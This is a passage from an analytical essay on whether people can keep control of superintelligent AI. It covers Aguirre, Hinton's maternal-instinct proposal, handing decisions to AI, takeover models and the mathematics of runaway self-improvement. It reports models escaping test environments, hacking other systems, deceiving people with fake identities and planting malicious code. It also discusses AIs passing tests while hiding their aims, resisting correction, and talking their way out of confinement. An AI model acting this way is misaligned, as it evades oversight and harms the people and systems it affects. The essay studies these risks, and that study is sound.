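The third argument concerns the conditions in which companies build AI. *Control Inversion* names competitive races, economic pressure to delegate, and the potential for AI systems to spread by themselves. A company that waits for its chief executive to make decisions loses to one that doesn't, even if both would have preferred to wait. This pressure to delegate doesn't depend on the AI being rebellious or superintelligent.

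Greenberg gave an example close to what was already possible in 2025. Someone gives a language model access to their email, bank account and Twitter account, tells it to make money, and goes to sleep. By morning it may have done 20,000 things. Checking them at ten seconds each would take more than 55 hours, so the owner will check a few and hope the rest are fine. Aguirre replied that autonomy and control are almost opposites, because autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input and control requires that input.

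This is a little too simple, because the owner could set a spending limit at the bank before going to bed, and the limit would hold all night with nobody watching. Setting boundaries is one of Aguirre's requirements for control. But a boundary protects only against what the person who set it foresaw. A spending limit, for example, would not prevent a libellous email.

When asked for his biggest fear, Aguirre named the present course of events, in which companies already push hard on simple targets such as attention and revenue, and AI would make them much better at it before institutions could respond. He also worries about a sudden runaway by a rogue AI, but the third argument doesn't depend on one, so it would still hold if self-improvement were shown to be slow.

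If a government made every company wait for its chief executive, no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting. Vinge also thought rivalry would defeat safeguards. But he took rivalry as given, while Aguirre thinks governments could restrain it, so on this point they disagree more about politics than about machines.

### Absorbing power instead of granting it

A tool gives its user more power. *Control Inversion* argues that AI will do this "less and less" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and will increasingly absorb power instead. Aguirre concludes that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner would not possess it for long, if at all, and winning would only determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

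If he is right, two steps of the escape-velocity argument are in tension. Vinge expected bans to fail because each advance gives its owner such a large advantage. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, owning one isn't an advantage, and anyone who holds both views has to explain why rivals would race to build one. The rivals may wrongly believe that they could control it. Each advance may bring a real advantage up to some threshold that nobody can locate, so one more step always looks worthwhile. Or the rivals, like Sutton, may not mind losing control.

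Even a government that accepted Aguirre's claim might not stop by itself. Let $p$ be the chance that whoever builds a superintelligence keeps control of it. Let $G$ be the government's gain if it builds one and keeps control, $R$ its loss if a rival does so, and $L$ its loss if control fails, whoever built the machine. If the rival will build one anyway, then getting there first is better than holding back by

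$$[pG-(1-p)L]-[-pR-(1-p)L]=p(G+R)$$

This is positive for any $p$ above zero, because the loss $L$ arrives either way and cancels out. If the rival would stop too, holding back is worth zero, and building is worthwhile only if

$$pG>(1-p)L$$

With a 10% chance of keeping control, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. So a government that is very pessimistic about control, but not certain it would fail, still has a reason to race a rival that is determined to build, and a much stronger reason to stop if the rival is willing to stop too. This crude model leaves out the possibility that racing makes control less likely, and any benefit from a delay.

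In line with this result, Aguirre told Greenberg that the United States and China would each have to conclude, for selfish reasons, that they didn't want such systems. If only one of them believes this, he said, "that's a problem". In July 2025 he thought both were closer to believing that they could control superintelligence and gain dominion from it, and he called changing their minds his first job.

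### What Aguirre concedes

*Control Inversion* acknowledges that a technical route to controlled superintelligence "might theoretically exist". Developers would use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. They would also have to take extreme care and expand the system's abilities gradually. Aguirre says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices.

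This is a large concession for a paper that calls superintelligence "fundamentally uncontrollable", because it limits the claim to systems built roughly as companies build them now. The paper also argues that people are far closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it, which is a point about timing. Both arguments are reasons not to build it yet, or not in this way, rather than reasons never to build it.

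It is also unclear how much safety a proof would provide. An engineer might prove that a system halts on command or never acts outside certain limits, but the person in charge still wouldn't understand most of what went on inside it. Engineers would also have to state each requirement mathematically, which is hard for one like "do no serious harm". Expanding the system gradually might help more, since people could check it at each stage before allowing the next.

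The policies that Aguirre recommended to Greenberg target AI that is at once autonomous, general and highly intelligent. He would cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and impose strict liability on systems with all three properties, so that a company would pay for harm even if it wasn't negligent. Systems with only one or two of the properties would get lighter treatment. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much besides drive. People could have both without superintelligence. Aguirre admits that narrow systems won't always be enough. A program that wrote good poetry, for instance, would be hard to build without the general abilities of a language model.

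### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reach a starker conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case is mostly about alignment. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its aims into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to have drives that nobody chose. They argue that it would take the resources people need to live, even if it hated no one, and that people would be unable to stop it.

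Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses these "alien drives" and the comparison with human evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans like sweet food and use contraception. The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but it is weaker evidence of how far apart the two will be. Unlike evolution, AI developers can test a system during training and correct it, although a system that understood the tests might learn to pass them without changing its aims.

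The book and Aguirre's paper have different weak points. If someone found a reliable way to give a machine benevolent aims, Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction would fail, but Aguirre's slow chief executive would be no better off. Their recommendation follows easily from their prediction, because almost nobody wants everyone to die, whereas Aguirre has to persuade people that losing control would be bad even if they survived it. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to machines built with anything like present methods, so their case, like Aguirre's, doesn't rule out building a different kind of machine later. They also don't think resistance is futile. Clark, in *Import AI 421*, describes a paper in which MIRI researchers list the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI.

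### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

More than 700 people had signed the letter at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later put the number above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. One of the laureates is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. A Future of Life Institute newsletter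 noted that Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, had signed the same letter as Bannon. The signatures show that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but they are not evidence that it would be uncontrollable, since people could sign without believing that.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, and the difference between them depends on whether anyone can ever meet the conditions. If control is a hard engineering problem, the prohibition lasts until engineers solve it, but if Aguirre is right about current methods, it lasts until developers abandon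 them. The separate condition about public support would block even a perfectly controllable superintelligence if most people didn't want it.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made a milder proposal in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers propose delaying superintelligence until 2040. They think people can slow it down but can't prevent it for good, which is close to the inevitability claim.

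### Whether an aligned system would need controlling

The main objection to Aguirre is that people might not need to overrule a superintelligence that wanted what was good for them. A small child has almost no control over its parents and is usually safer as a result.

Aguirre himself made the comparison with parents, to explain to Greenberg that a system can be safe without being under control. He also partly agreed with the objection. Since he thinks people won't be able to control a superintelligence, he said that "we probably have to have alignment if we're going to survive". He hopes that more capable systems will settle on moral principles compatible with human wellbeing, and sees some evidence that their values become more coherent as they improve.

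He replies that nobody should count on this. More capable systems will know better what people want, but he sees less reason to think that they will care. It is also unclear whose wishes an aligned system should follow. People disagree, and mathematicians have proved that no method of combining several people's preferences can meet all the conditions people might reasonably impose. Governments face the same difficulty daily and get by with imperfect methods, but citizens can replace a government that gets it wrong.

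Control matters most when alignment is slightly off. Aguirre told Greenberg that if you want a system to do only what you're happy with, either it must know your preferences in enormous detail, or you must be able to watch it, redirect it and stop it in time. If you can't do that, its knowledge of your preferences has to be right from the start and stay right through every later version. So people who give up control because they think the machine is aligned also give up the means to discover that it isn't and to do anything about it.

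This is a strong argument against building a superintelligence that is only probably aligned. It has less force against one whose alignment was somehow assured, and in that case Aguirre has to rely on what people value. He observes that people mostly want AI to do what they tell it, and would be alarmed by an AI that did as it pleased. Some might change their minds if the machine looked after them well, as parents look after a child. But parents' authority ends when the child grows up, and other adults can step in if the parents are cruel. A superintelligence might never hand back control, and no one would be able to step in.

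## The case that people could keep a say or give it up on their own terms

Sutton and Aguirre disagree about whether anyone should build a superintelligence, but both expect that building one would end human control. Other writers think people could keep some control or choose how to give it up. Some would set an AI's goals before it becomes powerful, and some would hand decisions over to AI once it had met certain conditions. Others doubt that any one AI will be strong enough to overpower everyone else.

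### Limiting abilities and choosing aims

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes two kinds of safeguard: limiting what a system can do and choosing its goals. Agar reviews both in a reply to Bostrom, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016).

The simplest limit is confinement, or "boxing", and Bostrom doubts it would hold. A system with no arms and no network connection might still produce radio waves by moving electrons around its own circuits. If people let it speak, it could talk its way out, as in Vinge's thought experiment, and if they didn't, they would lose the answers they built it for. A limit of this kind has to hold against every plan a cleverer opponent thinks of, whereas a system with a well-chosen aim wouldn't be looking for a way out.

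Bostrom also holds that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal, so intelligence alone would neither make a superintelligence kind nor prevent it from being kind. The difficulty is choosing the goal. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one whose goal is to make them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. These examples assume a machine that takes a short instruction literally, whereas present language models mostly understand what people mean. But Aguirre pointed out that a system can know what people want without caring about it.

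Bostrom thinks that people can set the aims of the first machines with human-level abilities, but that a superintelligent descendant of those machines would resist new aims the way people resist brainwashing. People therefore have to choose the right aims before anyone has seen how a superintelligence acts on them, and he wants to delay human-level AI until somebody knows how to choose them.

Agar grants that people could do little about a superintelligence that already had the goal of wiping them out. But he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one, and says Bostrom's thought experiments don't show that it is. He compares the control problem to making better car batteries, a problem engineers haven't solved yet but have good reason to expect to solve. His main reason is that machines acquire agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out in the world, only gradually. IBM's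 Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there, and somebody switched it off after the contest.

Agency did arrive gradually, as Agar expected, but that has protected people less than he hoped. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that leading models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, and that Meta disclosed a similar case in August. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the models were amoral rather than evil and were just trying to complete their goals, but Bostrom's worry never depended on malice. Gradual progress gives developers valuable chances to notice and correct such behaviour, but by 2026 they had already had several years of those chances.

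### Hinton's mother and infant

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that trying to keep humans dominant and AI submissive was "not going to work", because the machines would be much smarter than people and would find ways around human control. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he expects any intelligent agent to quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would still care about people once it had far surpassed them. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only existing case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

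Zhao (2025) reports his explanation that evolution bound mothers strongly to their infants, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. She responds because she already cares about the baby, not because it outwits her or gives orders she has to obey.

"Control" is a strong word for this, since a baby's influence over its mother meets none of Aguirre's five requirements for control. Hinton seems happy to give up even the power to fire the AI. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". He proposes alignment, together with a way for people to make their needs known.

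A machine able to rewrite itself might delete its maternal instinct. Hinton answers that most of the AI mothers wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The reasoning is sound, but it applies to any aim, including a slightly wrong one. An agent judges a proposed change to itself by the aims it has now, so a mother offered a pill that would stop her caring about her child would refuse it for the child's sake. A machine that cared about something slightly different, such as people staying calm, would protect that aim just as firmly and refuse to be corrected.

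Hinton's "most of them" also implies that some machines would drop the instinct. In a Toronto talk covered by BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said that only the caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. The caring AIs would have to stay stronger than the rogues, and people could do little to ensure that. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

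Hinton has never claimed to know how to build the instinct. One early attempt, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), reverses the roles and makes the AI the child. In a small simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water. A "child" network can serve them or earn a reward by carrying on with its own task. At first, a "mother" network blocks harmful actions and substitutes correct ones, while the child learns to reproduce the mother's judgements. Balogh then removes the mother and raises the reward for ignoring people.

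The child learns to give each action $a$ in situation $s$ a score

$$g^*(s,a) = 1 - C(s,a)$$

where $C$ is the smallest amount of harm that the child can guarantee not to exceed if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. The score therefore takes account of what an action leaves possible. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain before a request expires. Carrying on with the task for one step harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it, so it scores only 0.2. Replacing the water now scores 1.

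If any actions score at least ½, the child must choose among them, and it does so by its own reward. A softer rule would multiply the reward by the score, but a large enough reward could then outweigh the child's care. If helping were worth 3 to the child and scored 1, an action that scored 0.2 would win as soon as it was worth more than 15. Under the veto, the child would not choose that action while it could help instead, however large the reward. Balogh reports that networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

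The result depends on conditions that Hinton's superintelligence wouldn't meet. Balogh's world has 27 kinds of situation, its designer fixed in advance what counts as harm, and the child can't tamper with the veto. Balogh says there is no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto. A veto the child can't remove also limits what it can do rather than shaping what it wants, so the experiment supports the approach Hinton thinks will fail, but only in a world simple enough for that approach to work.

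Other critics object to the relationship itself. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN that his metaphor was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. Her objection would apply even if the method worked. TechCentral.ie's critic calls the metaphor sexist for assuming that care is feminine and means self-sacrifice.

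*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) gives one account of what people would lose. It treats caring as a set of skills, including noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees and coordinating with others. People keep these skills only by practising. Someone who lets an AI write all their messages and arguments stops working out what they think. A machine that met every need would leave people comfortable but with little they cared about, even if it never overruled them.

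Hinton could reply that good mothers don't do this. They want their children to become capable, and one of his slides in Toronto described AI that wants people to "realize their full but rather limited potential". His more basic reply is that there is no better option: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." That choice arises only if somebody builds a superintelligence. Hinton has called for a ban on developing one, but BetaKit reports that he also regards more powerful AI as inevitable. His proposal makes most sense as a fallback if the ban fails.

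### Handing over on conditions

Hinton would give up authority because he thinks people can't keep it, but Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give up most of it even if they could keep it. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a personal guest post while a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

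The essay gives three reasons for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI. Developers can aim directly for virtue, whereas evolution didn't select for it directly, so AI could be more compassionate and scrupulous than people. AI could also be far better at hard factual questions, such as how to prevent new weapons from threatening a whole civilisation. And it could decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid change. Aguirre's slow chief executive loses control because he can't keep up with his company, and Bentham's Bulldog treats the same difference in speed as a reason for people to hand decisions to AI.

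The essay also says what kind of AI should take over. It should reason about ethics and change its values when it finds good arguments, instead of preserving those of the present. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if this one were the first exception. The essay compares three futures. In the best, AI finds the correct values, if there are any, and acts on them. In the next, it acts on a fair compromise among the values that people would hold after careful reflection. In the last, nobody steers by any particular values, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge. The essay guesses that the compromise is worth less than 10% of the best future, and the unsteered future less than 10% of the compromise. Human rule would then achieve less than

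$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1%, of what was possible. Nearly all of that value would lie in distant space, in the lives of enormous numbers of conscious digital minds. Someone who doubts that such minds are possible, or that there is any duty to create them, has much less reason to accept the figure.

Before any general handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to meet six conditions:

- People have strong evidence that it isn't hiding its motives, either from its good behaviour when it could have misbehaved in important situations or from inspection of its inner workings.
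- It is good at moral philosophy, perhaps better than the best humans in the judgement of professional philosophers.
- It remains willing to change its values in response to new evidence.
- Its preferences are otherwise stable, unlike those of current systems.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it will make, and vastly superior to humans before it makes most of them.
- It has done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then in a period of joint decision-making with people.

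These conditions distinguish the proposal from accepting a superintelligence because resistance is futile. If nobody can stop a superintelligence, meeting people's conditions makes no difference. Under the proposal, a failed condition is a reason to wait, and people need to keep control until the handover so that they can refuse it. Bentham's Bulldog says the proposal favours what Faggella calls a worthy successor. The essay also uses inevitability as a supporting argument. It expects AI to make most important decisions eventually, whatever people want, and concludes that the open question is what kind of AI will make them. But the argument from better decisions does not depend on inevitability.

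One objection is that the proposal takes away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, so permanent human rule would exclude far more beings than a handover would. Giving digital minds political rights could be enough to bring about the transfer. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that democracy may be valuable mainly because it produces good decisions. The first reply assumes that somebody will create all those digital minds. If people chose not to, human rule would exclude nobody, and people would make that choice before the handover.

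The more serious difficulty is knowing whether the AI is right. Bentham's Bulldog argues that letting humans veto the AI's decisions would be like letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. But the beginner and Carlsen agree on what counts as winning, and the game soon shows who was right. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to strongly oppose an AI's most valuable advice, perhaps about the suffering of wild animals. In those cases, people deciding whether to trust the AI might be unable to tell a wise one from a misaligned one.

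The essay proposes first establishing that the AI is honest and good at philosophy, and then asking it. People would extend its powers as their evidence improved, and if the handover came early, they would keep a legal procedure for taking power back. That is sensible, but the procedure works only if the AI honours it, and a scheming AI would run a company well in order to be given a government. The plan therefore depends on evidence about the AI's motives. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic about getting that evidence and remarks that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, but a failure that killed everyone would come too late to inform the decision.

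### AI as a normal technology

The proposals so far all assume that a superintelligence will one day have power over everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject that assumption in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies that changed almost everything, such as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. The last stage is slow. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a sudden advance in a laboratory wouldn't bring an equally sudden increase in power over the world.

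Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Modern people can do far more than their ancestors because of better tools and institutions, not better brains, and AI adds to those tools. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, using familiar engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions. In their view, nobody would give a system an important job until it had proved reliable in less important ones.

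The incidents of July 2026 challenge this last point. Slow adoption limits only the power that people give to AI, and nobody had given those models permission to enter other organisations' computers. According to Egan's 2026 report, Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

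Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer in their essay, because they never relied on the models to behave well. They want defences outside the model and a society that can absorb failures and recover from them, and they expect defenders to use AI too. On that view, a break-in calls for better security rather than a new theory of AI. Hinton allowed in August 2026 that defenders may have more resources, but said an attacker needs to succeed only once. How much that matters depends on the damage a single success can do. Most computer systems recover from break-ins, and Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is much more convincing for harms of that size than for one that nobody could undo.

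### Power that takes nothing from people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power without caring about human flourishing, a premise Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. He then asks whether people would lose any power as a result.

An AI that gains power doesn't necessarily take it from people, because "power" has two meanings. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if one party holds it illegitimately, the other has lost something. But one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do much more, and her patients become able to do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. That is a reason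 to seek power to do things, so it takes a further argument to show that people would lose by it.

Bales distinguishes three ways AI might disempower people. It might dominate them by exercising illegitimate power over them. It might incapacitate them, leaving them unable to get food and shelter or build good lives. Or it might disenfranchise them, so that they no longer influenced the direction of civilisation. These can happen separately. For example, if people kept the Earth while AI built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, they could live well and still have no say in most of what happened. Bentham's Bulldog proposes almost the same arrangement as a fair compromise.

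AI might want power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one might not need their work or fear their opposition. Even within the zone, force has to be a better option than trade. Nations often trade for what they want from each other because war harms both sides and the aggressor can lose.

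A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a system values complete victory at $V$ and peaceful trade at $T$, that a failed attack would cost it $K$, and that an attack would succeed with probability $q$. Attacking is better than trading if

$$qV-(1-q)K>T, \quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{T+K}{V+K}$$

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the system ($V$), trade with people is worth 60 ($T$), and it would lose 100 if an attack failed ($K$). It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. If human labour lost most of its value and $T$ fell to 10, the threshold would be 55%. If success were certain, the system would attack whenever victory was worth more than trade.

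The same comparison applies to avoiding people, with $T$ as the value of keeping out of their way. Some writers use examples from biology and game theory to argue that avoidance is the more likely outcome. Rivals in nature mostly cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another, and greater ability makes all of these easier, as well as attack. A superintelligence that wanted more energy might find a new source instead of fighting over the existing ones. So a large capability gap doesn't by itself show that a misaligned system would attack. But a weaker species can die out when a stronger one ignores it, as many did when people took their land.

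Bales recognises that a system that takes resources can incapacitate people without wanting their labour, fearing them or exercising any power over them, so this route doesn't need a Goldilocks zone. He thinks the danger depends mostly on the scope of the system's goals. A program whose goal is to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more and might eventually take what people need to live.

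He therefore concedes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right that the machines will have abilities far beyond humans' and goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. He considers their arguments for those assumptions speculative, and guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

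## Whether self-improvement would run away

Bales's concession matters only if machines become far more capable than people. The usual reason for expecting this is step 1 of the escape-velocity argument, that machines will design ever better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Around the start of 2018, a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, disputed that this was certain. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess, and the author, who had studied the mathematics of such returns, thought it very plausible that the same would be true of machine design.

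What matters is how much each improvement speeds up the next, and economists who model this usually express it as a single exponent.

### The growth equation

Let $A$ be the capability of an AI system that works on its own improvement. A common model of its progress is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $k$ sets the pace and $r$ measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When $r=1$, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. When $r=0.5$ it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and when $r=1.5$ about 2.8 times as fast.

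To solve the equation, divide both sides by $A^r$ and integrate. For a system that starts at $A=1$, with $k=1$ a year, the result is

$$A(t) = \left[1+(1-r)t\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

or $e^t$ when $r$ is exactly 1. With $r=1.5$ this becomes $1/(1-t/2)^2$, and the denominator reaches zero after two years.

| Time | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
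| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

All three systems start out improving at the same rate. After a year, rough tests might not distinguish the system at 2.25 from the one at 2.7. An exponent above 1 also doesn't mean the explosion is close. With these starting values, the curve becomes vertical after $1/(r-1)$ years, which is ten years when $r=1.1$.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. The more modest prediction is that a system could follow a curve toward infinite capability for a long way before something stopped it.

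### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that later writers have adapted to AI. In that model,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If $\lambda=0.5$, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have had the easy ones.

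If the workforce stays the same size, the exponent on $A$ is $1-\beta$, which is below 1, so $A$ grows by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. This fits evidence cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

AI could change this by supplying the labour. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let $A$ now stand for efficiency, meaning how much work a system gets out of each unit of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the available computing power $C$ multiplied by $A$. Replacing $L$ with $CA$ gives

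$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so $r = 1+\lambda-\beta$. This is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which means that the extra researchers contribute more than the growing difficulty of the ideas takes away. With $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.4$, $r$ is 1.2 and growth explodes. If $\beta$ were 0.8, $r$ would be 0.8 and growth would fall behind an exponential.

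This model assumes that the number of researchers grows while their quality stays the same. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still had to do some of it, the fixed number of people would limit how fast the research could go.

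### How long each round takes

On the growth equation, anything faster than an exponential reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the rate of improvement is some other function of capability, $f(A)$, the time needed to climb from $A_0$ to infinity is

$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

and the curve becomes vertical only if this is finite. It is the same kind of test as the one for escape velocity. For $f(A)=A\log A$ the integral is infinite. A system that obeyed this rule and started at about 2.7 would pass 1,600 after two years and 500 million after three. It would outpace every exponential and still have a finite capability on every date.

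Ord's other result is about the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, but real feedback comes in rounds. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to get back to the microphone. In AI the steps can last months or years, since somebody has to design and train each new model before it can contribute to the next.

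Suppose that every round of self-improvement takes three months and doubles capability. Two years contain eight rounds, so capability grows 256-fold. If each round multiplied capability by a thousand, the result would be far larger but still finite, because multiplying eight finite numbers gives a finite number.

Now suppose that each round takes half as long as the one before, so that the rounds last 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. Together they take

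$$3+1.5+0.75+\cdots = \frac{3}{1-\tfrac{1}{2}} = 6 \text{ months}$$

An unlimited number of rounds of self-improvement would fit into half a year, so capability would go to infinity in that time even if each round added only the same small amount.

The rounds also have to shorten quickly enough. If they lasted 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 months and so on, with the $n$th taking $3/n$ months, there would be 30 in the first year and more than 1,600 in the second, but never infinitely many in a finite time. Ord proves that in a model of this kind the curve becomes vertical only if all the rounds together take a finite time and capability grows without limit, so even extremely large gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

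In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described a case that meets both conditions. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. If AI systems took over the work of designing faster computers, each doubling would also double the speed of the designers, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that half a year, and the whole infinite series four years. Moravec later found that the total time would still be finite if speeds grew more slowly, with the $n$th generation of machines $n^2$ times as fast as the first, but not if it were only $n$ times as fast.

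These series look much less plausible given how short the rounds become. In the six-month example, the tenth round lasts about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds. In that time the system would have to design, build and test a better successor. According to Ord, replacing the most advanced method of printing computer chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. But it will probably soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same.

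Ord therefore thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. But growth can be very fast without the curve becoming vertical. If each round improved capability by 10%, three-month rounds would give 46% growth a year, while one-week rounds would multiply capability by more than 140 in a year.

### How a rise could end

Ord describes one plausible course of events. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. It might stop at the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier, at the limits of the training data, the type of chip or the basic design of neural networks.

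A rise could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI makes it a thousand times cheaper, the total is still just over 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a rise a "growth spurt" and think spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of model training than others. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* similarly points out that an AI company employs theorists, coders, systems engineers, people who find training data and people who test for safety, and that some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others.

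Computing power might also limit self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped mostly at large scales, and illustrate it with an extreme case in which capability equals $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used in training. With $T=100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more data centres. The limit wouldn't be permanent, since a company with better models can earn the money to build data centres, but building them takes longer than writing code.

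Self-improvement could also run away without producing a superintelligence. Many tasks in AI research, such as making a program run faster, have quick, clear tests of success. A system could become superhuman at these and remain mediocre at work that is hard to score. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions the usual inference that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence in every domain. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might make a discovery that quickly broadened its abilities, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

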